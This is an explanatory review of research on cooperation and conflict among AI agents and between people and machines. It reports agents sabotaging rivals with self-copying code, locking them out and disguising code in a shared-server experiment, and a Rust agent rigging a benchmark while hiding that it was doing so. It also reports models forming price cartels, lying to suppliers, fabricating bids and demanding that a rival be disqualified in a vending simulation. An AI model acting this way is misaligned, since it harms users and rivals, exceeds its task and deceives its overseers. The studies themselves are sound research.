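Retaliation shows in how much a partner's defection changes a model's next move, so a model that always defects isn't retaliating. In Affonso's matches, a partner's defection greatly changed what Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did next, but it hardly affected GPT-5 Nano, which rarely cooperated with anyone. So the models that retaliate most strongly in these games are ones that cooperate readily with a cooperative partner.

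It is less clear how soon they forgive. Affonso found that Opus 4.6 cooperated after fewer than 5% of its partners' defections, whereas in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments the much older Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it. This may not mean that newer models are less forgiving, because the two figures cover different situations. The 63% covers only rounds in which the model had cooperated and its partner had not. Affonso's figure also includes long runs of mutual defection against opponents that never cooperate, where forgiving would achieve nothing.

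*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* looks for the strategy a player follows across a whole game, instead of studying single replies. The researchers trained a program to recognise four known strategies in artificial games, some of which had errors in 5% of moves. The best version identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time in games with errors. The researchers then applied the program to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models.

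Win-stay, lose-shift, one of the four strategies, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, under the usual payoffs. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

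| Strategy | Average points a round between two such players, 1% of moves going wrong | Average points a permanent defector earns against it in exactly ten rounds, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 14 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 26 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 30 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 2.99 | 50 |

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from accidents almost as well as generous tit-for-tat, but it is weak against a permanent defector because it cooperates every second round. The defector then earns 30 points in ten rounds, as much as each player would earn if both always cooperated.

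The most common strategy label was win-stay, lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), unconditional cooperation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%). Newer models have replaced all four.

These shares are weaker evidence about forgiveness than they seem, because the researchers gave each game every label that fitted it. A game in which both players cooperate in all ten rounds fits unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift equally well, since the three strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection. GPT-4o's labels were spread fairly evenly over these three, as they would be if many of its games contained no defections.

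Mistral Large's behavior hints at retaliation more directly, because its defections jumped in round two. The researchers think it could be retaliating for a defection in round one, or probing its partner while limiting the worst possible loss. Comparing games in which the partner defected in round one with games in which it didn't would help distinguish these explanations. In the researchers' three-player public goods game, cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and then fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The researchers suggest that the models treat an early free rider as a worse sign in Vietnamese.

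The errors in this study occurred only in the artificial games, not in the models' own play. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did reverse some of the models' moves. Their neutral agents seldom returned to cooperation after mutual defection, even when messages helped them repair trust, whereas a win-stay, lose-shift player would try to return every time. Noise is therefore likely to do lasting damage to cooperation between agents like these, because they respond to an accident as if it were deliberate and are then rarely the first to cooperate again.

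### Three agents on one server

Anthropic tested agents with real tools after seeing similar behaviour in actual use. Three copies of the same Claude model each got their own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python, which each agent had to convert to a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

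The three goals were incompatible, so agents that did their jobs properly undid one another's work, at first without intending any harm. The agents didn't know why their work was disappearing, and every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work, sometimes with code that could copy itself. They cut off one another's access, kept shutting down one another's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's or as something harmless.

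This resembles an accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players, except that these agents became more aggressive as the conflict went on, whereas tit-for-tat answers a defection with one of the same size.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to go on |
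| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when time runs out |

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. The newer models, Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, mostly settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

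In many of the truces, agents wrote apologies in the shared files, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

A truce between agents is not always good for their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a tournament to find out which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them, though that decision was the users' to make.

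Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own tasks for the group. According to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the research organisation METR documented one agent that doubted whether an experiment was worth ending its own run for, before other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

### Truces that began with a lockout

Anthropic does not conclude from Mythos 5's figure of 98% that conflict between agents will fade as models improve, because the figure reflects only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Such an episode counts as a truce even if two agents were unable to work for part of it.

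Locking out a rival takes technical skill, so a more capable model can do it sooner, perhaps before it has worked out what the conflict is about. To make peace, it has to realise that the rival is following instructions of its own. Once it controls the server, the others can no longer undo its work, so it has time to reconsider and the power to restore their access. Anthropic does not explain the reversals in this much detail, but it observes that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force more quickly.

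One Mythos Preview agent's reasoning shows how close the decision can be. The agent called cutting off the others' access "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable for everyone.

Anthropic therefore argues that prosocial behaviour is separate from other capabilities and does not improve automatically with them, but its evidence supports a weaker claim. The newest models had much better final outcomes than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so prosocial behaviour and capability did rise together to some extent. However, the models also differ in their training, and the improvement may have had nothing to do with greater skill at the task. The lockouts do show that a model can be very good at ending a conflict and still be quick to use force in it.

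Anthropic suspects that success depends on whether a model consistently considers what others want and how they will react. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst because they repeatedly failed to do this. An agent also needs the judgement to stop and ask a person when its instructions lead to a fight, but this is hard to combine with training it to overcome obstacles without help.

### Revenge or clearing the way?

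An agent that locks out a rival after the rival overwrites its work may be retaliating, or it may only be removing an obstacle. It might have done the same to a faulty program that kept restoring the old version. Motives are also hard to tell apart in games, because a player who defects after a partner's defection both hits back and avoids earning 0 again.

The episodes contain evidence for both readings. When one agent won by force, the conflict ended once its rival was locked out, although the rival would then have been an easy target for more revenge. This suggests that the winner was trying to get the job done. The truces suggest that this was not the agents' only concern. Their instructions were just as incompatible after a truce as before it, so an agent that only wanted to clear the way had no reason to stop. According to Anthropic, the agents stopped seeing the others' behaviour as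 hostility and came to see it as the result of conflicting instructions. Beliefs about intention therefore seem to have mattered, although the agents may also have concluded that their users would not want a fight.

A few changes to the experiment would help to separate the two motives:

- Replace the rivals with an automatic program that undoes the agent's work equally often. If the agent fights the program just as hard, it is removing obstacles.
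- Let the agent finish its task, move the rivals to another server, and leave it able to damage their work there. An agent that still does so is retaliating, since it gains nothing for its task.
- Keep the obstacle the same but vary the harm. One rival could merely occupy the server, while another also deletes the agent's files. If the second rival suffers more, even though removing either would be equally useful, this points to retaliation.

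Whether agents retaliate affects how to end their conflicts. Giving each agent its own workspace should end a conflict over an obstacle, but a retaliating agent may continue after the obstacle is gone. Explaining why the damage happened should work better on a retaliating agent.

All three agents in an episode were copies of one model, which probably made truces easier, since copies tend to decide alike. For example, if each agent has an 80% chance of being willing to stop, all three are willing in only 51% of episodes when they decide independently, but in 80% when they always decide alike. Anthropic's results do not cover mixed groups, such as two Mythos 5 agents sharing a server with one Sonnet 4.6 agent. Those three might never all agree to stop, which a truce requires, or the two Mythos 5 agents might lock the third agent out.

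### Competing vending machines

Different models do interact in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* presents the single-player version, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can compete on price, make deals and break them, but they cannot lock one another out.

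*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a conflict between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The models could email one another under human names. They knew the others were AI models, but not which name belonged to which model. They could also complain to a management address, but every complaint received an acknowledgement and none led to an intervention.

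All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol because undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus then matched Sol's price. In response, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

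Matching Sol's price looks like tit-for-tat, but it was also in Opus's own interest, since Opus gave up one cent a bottle to get its customers back. It also punished Sol only weakly. Suppose all customers buy from the cheapest machine and split equally when prices are the same. With everyone at $2.15, each seller earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles. If Sol undercuts the others by a cent, it earns 64 cents on all the bottles, which nearly triples its profit. Once the others match its price, it earns 64 cents on a third of them. If Sol had the whole market for one day, losing a cent a bottle afterward would take 127 days to cancel out the gain. To deter such a move, the others would have had to cut their prices much further, giving up more of their own profit.

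Sol's complaint is harder to explain as self-defence, because Sol asked for a penalty against a rival for charging the same price Sol did. But a disqualification would have removed a competitor, so even this complaint could have been an attempt to gain an advantage.

"Cooperation" in these games means that sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense, so a model that reliably keeps the deal helps the other sellers and harms everyone else. When Sol broke the deal, customers gained a cent a bottle.

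### Did training make Claude aggressive?

Anderson reports that earlier Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and training meant to make Claude resist adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. This explanation is plausible because a model that learns to treat other agents as likely exploiters may threaten agents that have done nothing to it, just as some of Fehr and Gächter's free riders punished contributors because they expected an attack.

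Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs found none of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

The misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also invented a cheaper competing supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers and broke truces. In the latest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though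 it still lied to suppliers. Opus 5, by comparison, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

| Claude model | Price cartels | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | In all six games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Never | Yes |

Opus 4.8 colluded without deceiving anyone, as far as Andon Labs could find, and Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers without colluding, so a single kind of training probably doesn't explain both the cartels and the deception. Anthropic may have brought back something like the old training after Opus 4.8, or other parts of the training may have had the same effect. Successive models differ in too many ways to tell which. A much better test would be to train two versions of one model that differ only in whether they learn to resist adversarial agents,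 and let both compete against the same rivals.

Leaving the training out may have reduced earnings. In the single-player version, Opus 4.8 earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models, and Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, averaged $9,235 compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. But collusion can't explain these differences, because the single-player version has no rivals to collude with. Honest models can also score high, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, has the highest average, at $15,515.

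Owners who choose by profit still have little reason to prefer Astra to GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Sol averaged $14,428, which is $1,087 less than Astra, but a year's run costs $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra. After fees, Astra's lead shrinks to $381, well within the ±$1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average alone.

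## How do people and AI agents affect each other's cooperation?

An agent's earnings also depend on how people treat it. In single encounters, Americans took advantage of a cooperative machine far more often than of a cooperative person. People cooperated with a language model at least as much as with one another in longer games where they could chat with it. Researchers know less about how AI members change a human group, because most studies of this used simple scripts or mathematical models.

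### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played for money with either another person or an AI agent. The agents were simple scripts that cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

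| Decision | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

People seem to have cooperated less with machines than with people because they expected the machine to cooperate and could earn more by exploiting it. Distrust does not explain the gap, since first players trusted machines as readily as people, and among second players, 79% expected a person to trust them and 83% expected an AI agent to. A desire to beat machines does not explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator puts a player ahead of the partner but earns less than cooperating, and the gap was not significant. In Chicken, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for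 both, exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating, and the gap returned.

An agent earns more by trusting than by stopping only if at least 43% of second players share. With 34% sharing, trusting earns it 24 points on average and stopping earns it 30. Owners who keep the agents that earn most would therefore end up with agents that trust nobody. Karpus and colleagues have a similar worry about machines that learn from their own dealings with people.

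### How much does guilt matter?

Guilt helps keep people from exploiting each other, but they may feel none toward a machine. In the last of the nine experiments, a partner took a risk to help a player, with nothing extra to gain, and the player could then exploit that partner. Only 22% of players reciprocated when the partner was an AI agent, compared with 43% when it was a person, and those who exploited the AI agent felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a person.

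Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma again with 600 people in Japan. Among second players in the Trust game, 56% shared with an AI agent and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI agent and 41% with a person. Neither difference was significant. An agent that trusted Japanese players would average 39 points and gain by doing so, although the same agent would lose by trusting Americans.

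Across both games, people in Japan cooperated somewhat less with AI than with humans (61% against 69%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so it does not show that people in Japan never exploit machines. There is better evidence that the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI was smaller in Japan than in the United States. That held in the Trust game but was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma.

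Players who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting a machine and 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting a machine and felt about as guilty after exploiting a person. These ratings leave out players who didn't exploit their partner because they would have felt guilty. In the Trust game, that could be up to three quarters of the Americans paired with a person but only a third of those paired with a machine, so the gap between Americans' guilt towards people and towards machines is probably larger than the ratings show.

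Guilt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Japanese players felt guiltier about exploiting a machine than Americans did about exploiting a person, yet 44% of Japanese second players took the money from a machine and only 25% of Americans took it from a person. The link between guilt and exploitation is also only a correlation. A stronger test would vary how guilty people expect to feel, for example by describing the same agent differently, and measure whether those who expect more guilt exploit it less.

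### When people learn that their partner is a machine

People in the Trust game met their partner only once, but in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. About half played with a person and the rest with S++, a learning program that is not a language model. S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. About half of each group received false information about whether their partner was human.

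People cooperated slightly more with the program (46%) than with other people (41%), but believing that the partner was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the program's advantage. This belief made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, it reduced cooperation whether or not the partner had just cooperated, and the gap persisted over 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 other participants that people do better when they treat the machine like a human, but this advice had little effect on their behavior.

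As people defected, the program also lowered the payoff it expected, which started at the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns. It ended up expecting least from people who knew they were playing a program, and the less it expects, the less it tries to reach mutual cooperation. A learning agent can therefore become less cooperative when people are reluctant to cooperate. Hiding that the agent is an AI would avoid this, but Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't tell who is human may start to treat other people worse too.

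### Talking to a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, or with another person. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. In each round, both players earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

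| Partner | Chat | People cooperated | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | about 77% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in roughly 90% or more of games in every condition, so the differences came from the people. Without chat, people started by cooperating only 50% to 65% of the time, and about 40% of them seemed to defect throughout. Constant defection was a mistake because GPT-5.2 played much like tit-for-tat, against which a permanent defector averages 105 points a game and a steady cooperator averages 150. Some players appear to have learned this, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

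The result is compatible with people exploiting AI agents in single encounters, because the incentives differ. A second player in the Trust game gains 30 points by exploiting a machine and loses nothing, whereas a player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 7 points and then loses 24 on average in the next round. People who cooperate under these conditions may be acting out of self-interest.

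When players could chat before every round, their most common strategy with another person was tit-for-tat, used by 40%. With GPT-5.2, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, which 40% used, compared with 15% with another person. This could let a less cooperative model exploit people. But GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first that, in most games, players had little chance to show whether their cooperation was conditional.

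Two features of the design weaken the comparisons. The sessions without chat and those with human partners took place in Birmingham, and the others in Lancaster. People also had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 but 40 seconds with a person. These differences could explain the 8-point advantage over human partners, but are unlikely to explain the 35-point increase when chat was available. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether players cooperate less with a machine than with a person when they can't chat.

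People's cooperation also depends on how the agent behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people met a new partner in each of ten rounds and exchanged messages before choosing. They cooperated as much with fair language-model agents as with people, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. No agent could return a favor or retaliate in a later round, so the difference must have come from the messages or from what people had learned about such agents in earlier rounds.

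### One machine among three people

People in groups have less information about any one member. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) added one scripted player to each group of three people for a ten-round public goods game. The scripted player contributed all of its 100 tokens, nothing, or the group's previous average. Half of the groups were told that this player was an AI, and the other half that it was human. After each round, people saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings.

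People contributed about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, regardless of how the fourth player was labelled. A test on 236 participants put any effect of the label below 5 tokens. That limit is less certain than it looks, because there were only about 80 groups and the analysis treats the three people in each group as independent, although they reacted to one another.

The free-riding script did not significantly lower people's contributions, which is the most direct evidence so far on whether people give up when an AI member contributes nothing. This is partly because Mutzner and colleagues held the group's previous contributions constant when estimating each script's effect, and a free rider discourages people mainly by lowering those contributions. People gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token from the others in the previous round. If that refers to the other three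 players' average, replacing a full contributor with a free rider would lower each person's contribution in the next round by about 5 tokens. However, the simple averages show no clear drop, and contributions were slightly higher with the free rider than with the script that matched the group.

People may react more strongly when they can see who is free riding. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) put scripted players that gave everything or nothing into 24-player networks and found that people generally gave more when others gave more.

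### What a fixed minority does to a population

Ten rounds give people little time to copy what works for others. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an average of ten rounds can illustrate what might happen in the long run. In this example, one tenth of the population are AI agents with a fixed strategy. People either play tit-for-tat or always defect, and they copy whichever strategy earns more.

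| What the AI agents do | Share of people who must play tit-for-tat for it to out-earn defection |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 6% |
| Always defect | 7% |
| Play tit-for-tat | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 19% |

In this calculation, agents that always cooperate do more harm than agents that always defect, because they reward the people who exploit them. If the agents play tit-for-tat, even the first person to reciprocate earns more than the defectors. The calculation leaves out errors and applies only to pairs, but it is consistent with the experiment in which fair agents drew more cooperation than agents that always cooperated.

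### Relying on the machines

Generous agents can also weaken cooperation when a group needs only a certain number of contributors. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this. At least three of six members must each give up a tenth of their money, or everyone risks losing what they have left. Some members are agents that contribute with a fixed probability *p*. The others represent people and copy those who earn more.

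Take a group of three people and three agents. One person's contribution makes a difference only if the agents contribute nothing and both other people contribute. Even if those two certainly will, contributing pays only when

*r*(1 − *p*) > 0.1,

where *r* is the probability of losing everything if the group fails. With a risk of 90%, a person should stop contributing once the agents do so more than 89% of the time. Because the other two people are not certain to contribute, people in the model stop sooner than that. The group then fails whenever the agents do, so moderately reliable agents can lead to more failures than very unreliable ones.

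In groups of four agents and two people, the people never cooperate, because the payoffs used by Terrucha and colleagues assume that the agents either all contribute or all hold back. Two people are too few to reach the target alone, and four agents reach it without them. If each agent instead decided independently, with a 50% chance of contributing, exactly two would contribute in 37.5% of groups, and one person's contribution would then be enough to reach the target. The result therefore fits copies of one model that act alike better than a mixture of models.

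Whether agents help also depends on the level of risk and on whether they replace people or join them. When the risk is low, agents raise the success rate. When it is high, teams in which cooperative agents replace some of the people succeed less often than teams of six people, but adding agents to a team too small to reach the target alone always helps if the agents contribute at least some of the time.

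Terrucha and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with groups of three people and three pre-programmed agents. These groups avoided the loss no more often than groups of six people, but the people in them earned more on average, as they would if they left some of the contributing to the agents. The same may happen with language models if they behave enough like fixed agents. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that four of five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. In mixed-model groups, however, the whole group could fail if one agent contributed too little in the last round.

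### Changing who plays with whom

Programs can increase cooperation in a human group by influencing who partners with whom, even if they contribute nothing themselves. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. In some networks, simple programs that knew only their local surroundings intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at baseline to 79.4% at the end. This worked better than adding programs as extra players, probably because cooperators could leave a free rider without also leaving each other.

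In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (2023), programs scripted to give little helped people to reciprocate. Players could give away 30 units a round, so someone who received 20 units from each of two neighbours could not return both gifts in full. Small gifts presumably helped because people could return them by giving only a little.

### Do people and AI agents punish each other?

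There seems to be no experiment in which people and language models can pay to punish one another. GPT-5.2 did retaliate by defecting, and it did so for longer than human players. People carried out their threats to punish in only about half of the cases where their partner defected. But defecting also protects a player's own score, so neither result shows who would pay to punish.

People withhold help from selfish machines. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025) reports how often people gave a token to a player who had refused to give one to someone else.

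| Who refused to give | To a machine | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | 11% | 12% |
| A person | 22% | 16% |

People helped selfish machines least, and they were more forgiving of someone who had refused to help a machine than of someone who had refused to help a person. The low rates of help for machines may partly reflect less generosity towards machines in general. People also gave up nothing by withholding a token, so the results are weak evidence about whether they would sacrifice something of their own to punish.

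People may pay less to punish a machine than to punish a person. Fehr and Gächter suggested that people punish free riders out of anger, and if so, weaker anger should mean less punishment. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* cites a brain-scanning study in which unfair offers from a machine caused less activity in a region associated with negative emotion than those from a person. Most people in the AI-labelled groups of Mutzner and colleagues also said they would not blame the AI for a failure.

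Punishment may still be useful in groups with machines. According to Mutzner and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Makovi and others found that people who believed all their partners were machines cooperated more when punishment was possible. But they cooperated less than they did with people unless punishment was combined with rewards.

### Who pays when a machine loses?

Fines work on people because people want to keep their money. The free-riding script in Mutzner and colleagues' groups would have contributed nothing no matter how many tokens it lost. A language model usually has no money of its own, so a fine affects its behavior only if its instructions or training make it try to avoid fines.

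In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023), participants did not think that automated players want money or feel a need to avoid bans, but expected them to act as if they did because of their programming. People might therefore fine a machine to try to change its behaviour, even if they don't think it can suffer.

People care more about a machine's earnings when a person receives them. In a study of 1,198 participants, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), people were substantially more generous and more inclined to reciprocate when they knew that a human would get the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. An organisation may be too remote to have the same effect. Karpus and colleagues told some American participants in 2021 that the AI agent was earning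 money for an institution, and many still exploited it in the Trust game.

These experiments support the idea that an owner's interests change how people treat an agent, but they do not show that fining the owner changes how the agent behaves. If an agent gains 12 tokens a round by free riding and its owner pays 18 in fines, the owner has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions, but first has to notice the loss and trace it to the free riding. The owner could also tell the agent to retaliate against whoever imposed the fine. An experiment could test whether fining owners changes agents' behavior by paying each agent's earnings to a human owner, letting the owner change the agent's instructions between rounds, and comparing fines that the owner sees with fines that appear only in the agent's prompt.

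## Which rules and institutions keep a mixed population cooperating?

Fining an owner whose agent free rides requires someone who can impose the fine and a record of who owns each agent, and many groups of agents have neither. Other rules can make defection unprofitable without fines, and some make it impossible. In theory, several of these rules should work about equally well, but language models do much better with some than others.

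### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* tested four mechanisms on four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other, so each gains by naming a price just below the other's. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every model played every other, and the prompts told each to maximise its own points.

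- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see what those partners did in their last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediator:** players can hand their move to a mediator that follows a published rule.
- **Contract:** players can agree to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

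For mediators and contracts, each player proposed a design and a vote decided which one the group used. In the table, 0% is what players earn if everybody defects and 100% is what they earn if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After higher-earning models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
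| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Under each mechanism, self-interested players can sustain full cooperation, although another round must be likely enough if the mechanism relies on repeated play. Universal defection is also stable, so players still have to find the cooperative solution and expect the others to use it.

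We can learn little about mixed populations from the last column, because selection removes the models that handle a mechanism badly. With a mediator, GPT-4o earned only 24% of the possible gain, while both versions of Gemini earned more than 85%. If owners keep a model like GPT-4o for other reasons, the middle column is the better guide.

### Why reputation did so badly

Reputation should work like repetition, except that a defector loses the cooperation of its next partner instead of its current one. Fuller records should help because, unlike a bare list of moves, they can show that a player defected against a known defector and so may have been punishing it. They did not help in *CoopEval*, although the gap between 32% and 23% is within the margin of error.

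Other results suggest that the models did not understand the value of a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, although a good reputation should have been less valuable then. Models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This comparison is imperfect because players lacked a history only in the first round, when everyone was new. But if the same pattern held for newcomers to an established group, an agent would do best by changing its identity as often as possible.

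An agent may be able to build up a valuable reputation, cheat, and then abandon its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets where this is possible. Suppose cheating brings 12 tokens, registering a new name is free, and newcomers earn 2 tokens less than established agents in each of their first three rounds. An agent that cheats and starts again loses 6 tokens as a newcomer, so it still gains 6 overall. Treating newcomers worse could remove that gain, but it would also hurt honest newcomers. A deposit that only cheats forfeit avoids this harm, but to deter cheating on its own it must exceed 24 tokens if half of all cheating goes undetected. *Tempting the Agent* also proposes financial penalties as a complement to reputation.

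An agent with several identities can also use them to praise itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry where AI agents list their identities and collect reviews. Most of the identities were placeholders with no working agent, and manipulation through fake identities was widespread on all three blockchains that hosted the registry. Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a reputation system can disregard repeated endorsements from the same source.

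Even with that remedy, an owner can keep the name and change the model, and two versions of a model can differ sharply in how much they cooperate. To be a reliable guide to the next deal, a record would therefore have to list which model earned it.

### A market with more and more cheats

Ng and Shen tried a wider range of mechanisms in their market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. After round 50, they added four programs that cheated in every trade, then four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. By the end, almost half of the traders were cheats. The table shows what the average honest agent earned.

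| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partner | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court for complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

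Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with language models told to sabotage it, honest agents at first earned 14% more. They attribute this to the extra trading partners, but it could also be chance. If chance can change a total by 14%, the order of the middle four rows means little. The mediator's 29% lead over messages alone and the 43% loss under peer sanctions are more likely to be real.

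Letting members choose their partners removes the gain from cheating because a known cheat runs out of victims. When agents could cut their trading links to cheats and ask for links to agents with better scores, their earnings barely fell as cheats arrived. This works only if there are enough alternative partners and cheats can't change their names. The group must also be able to withhold the benefit from one member, which may not be possible with a shared server.

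### Contracts and mediators

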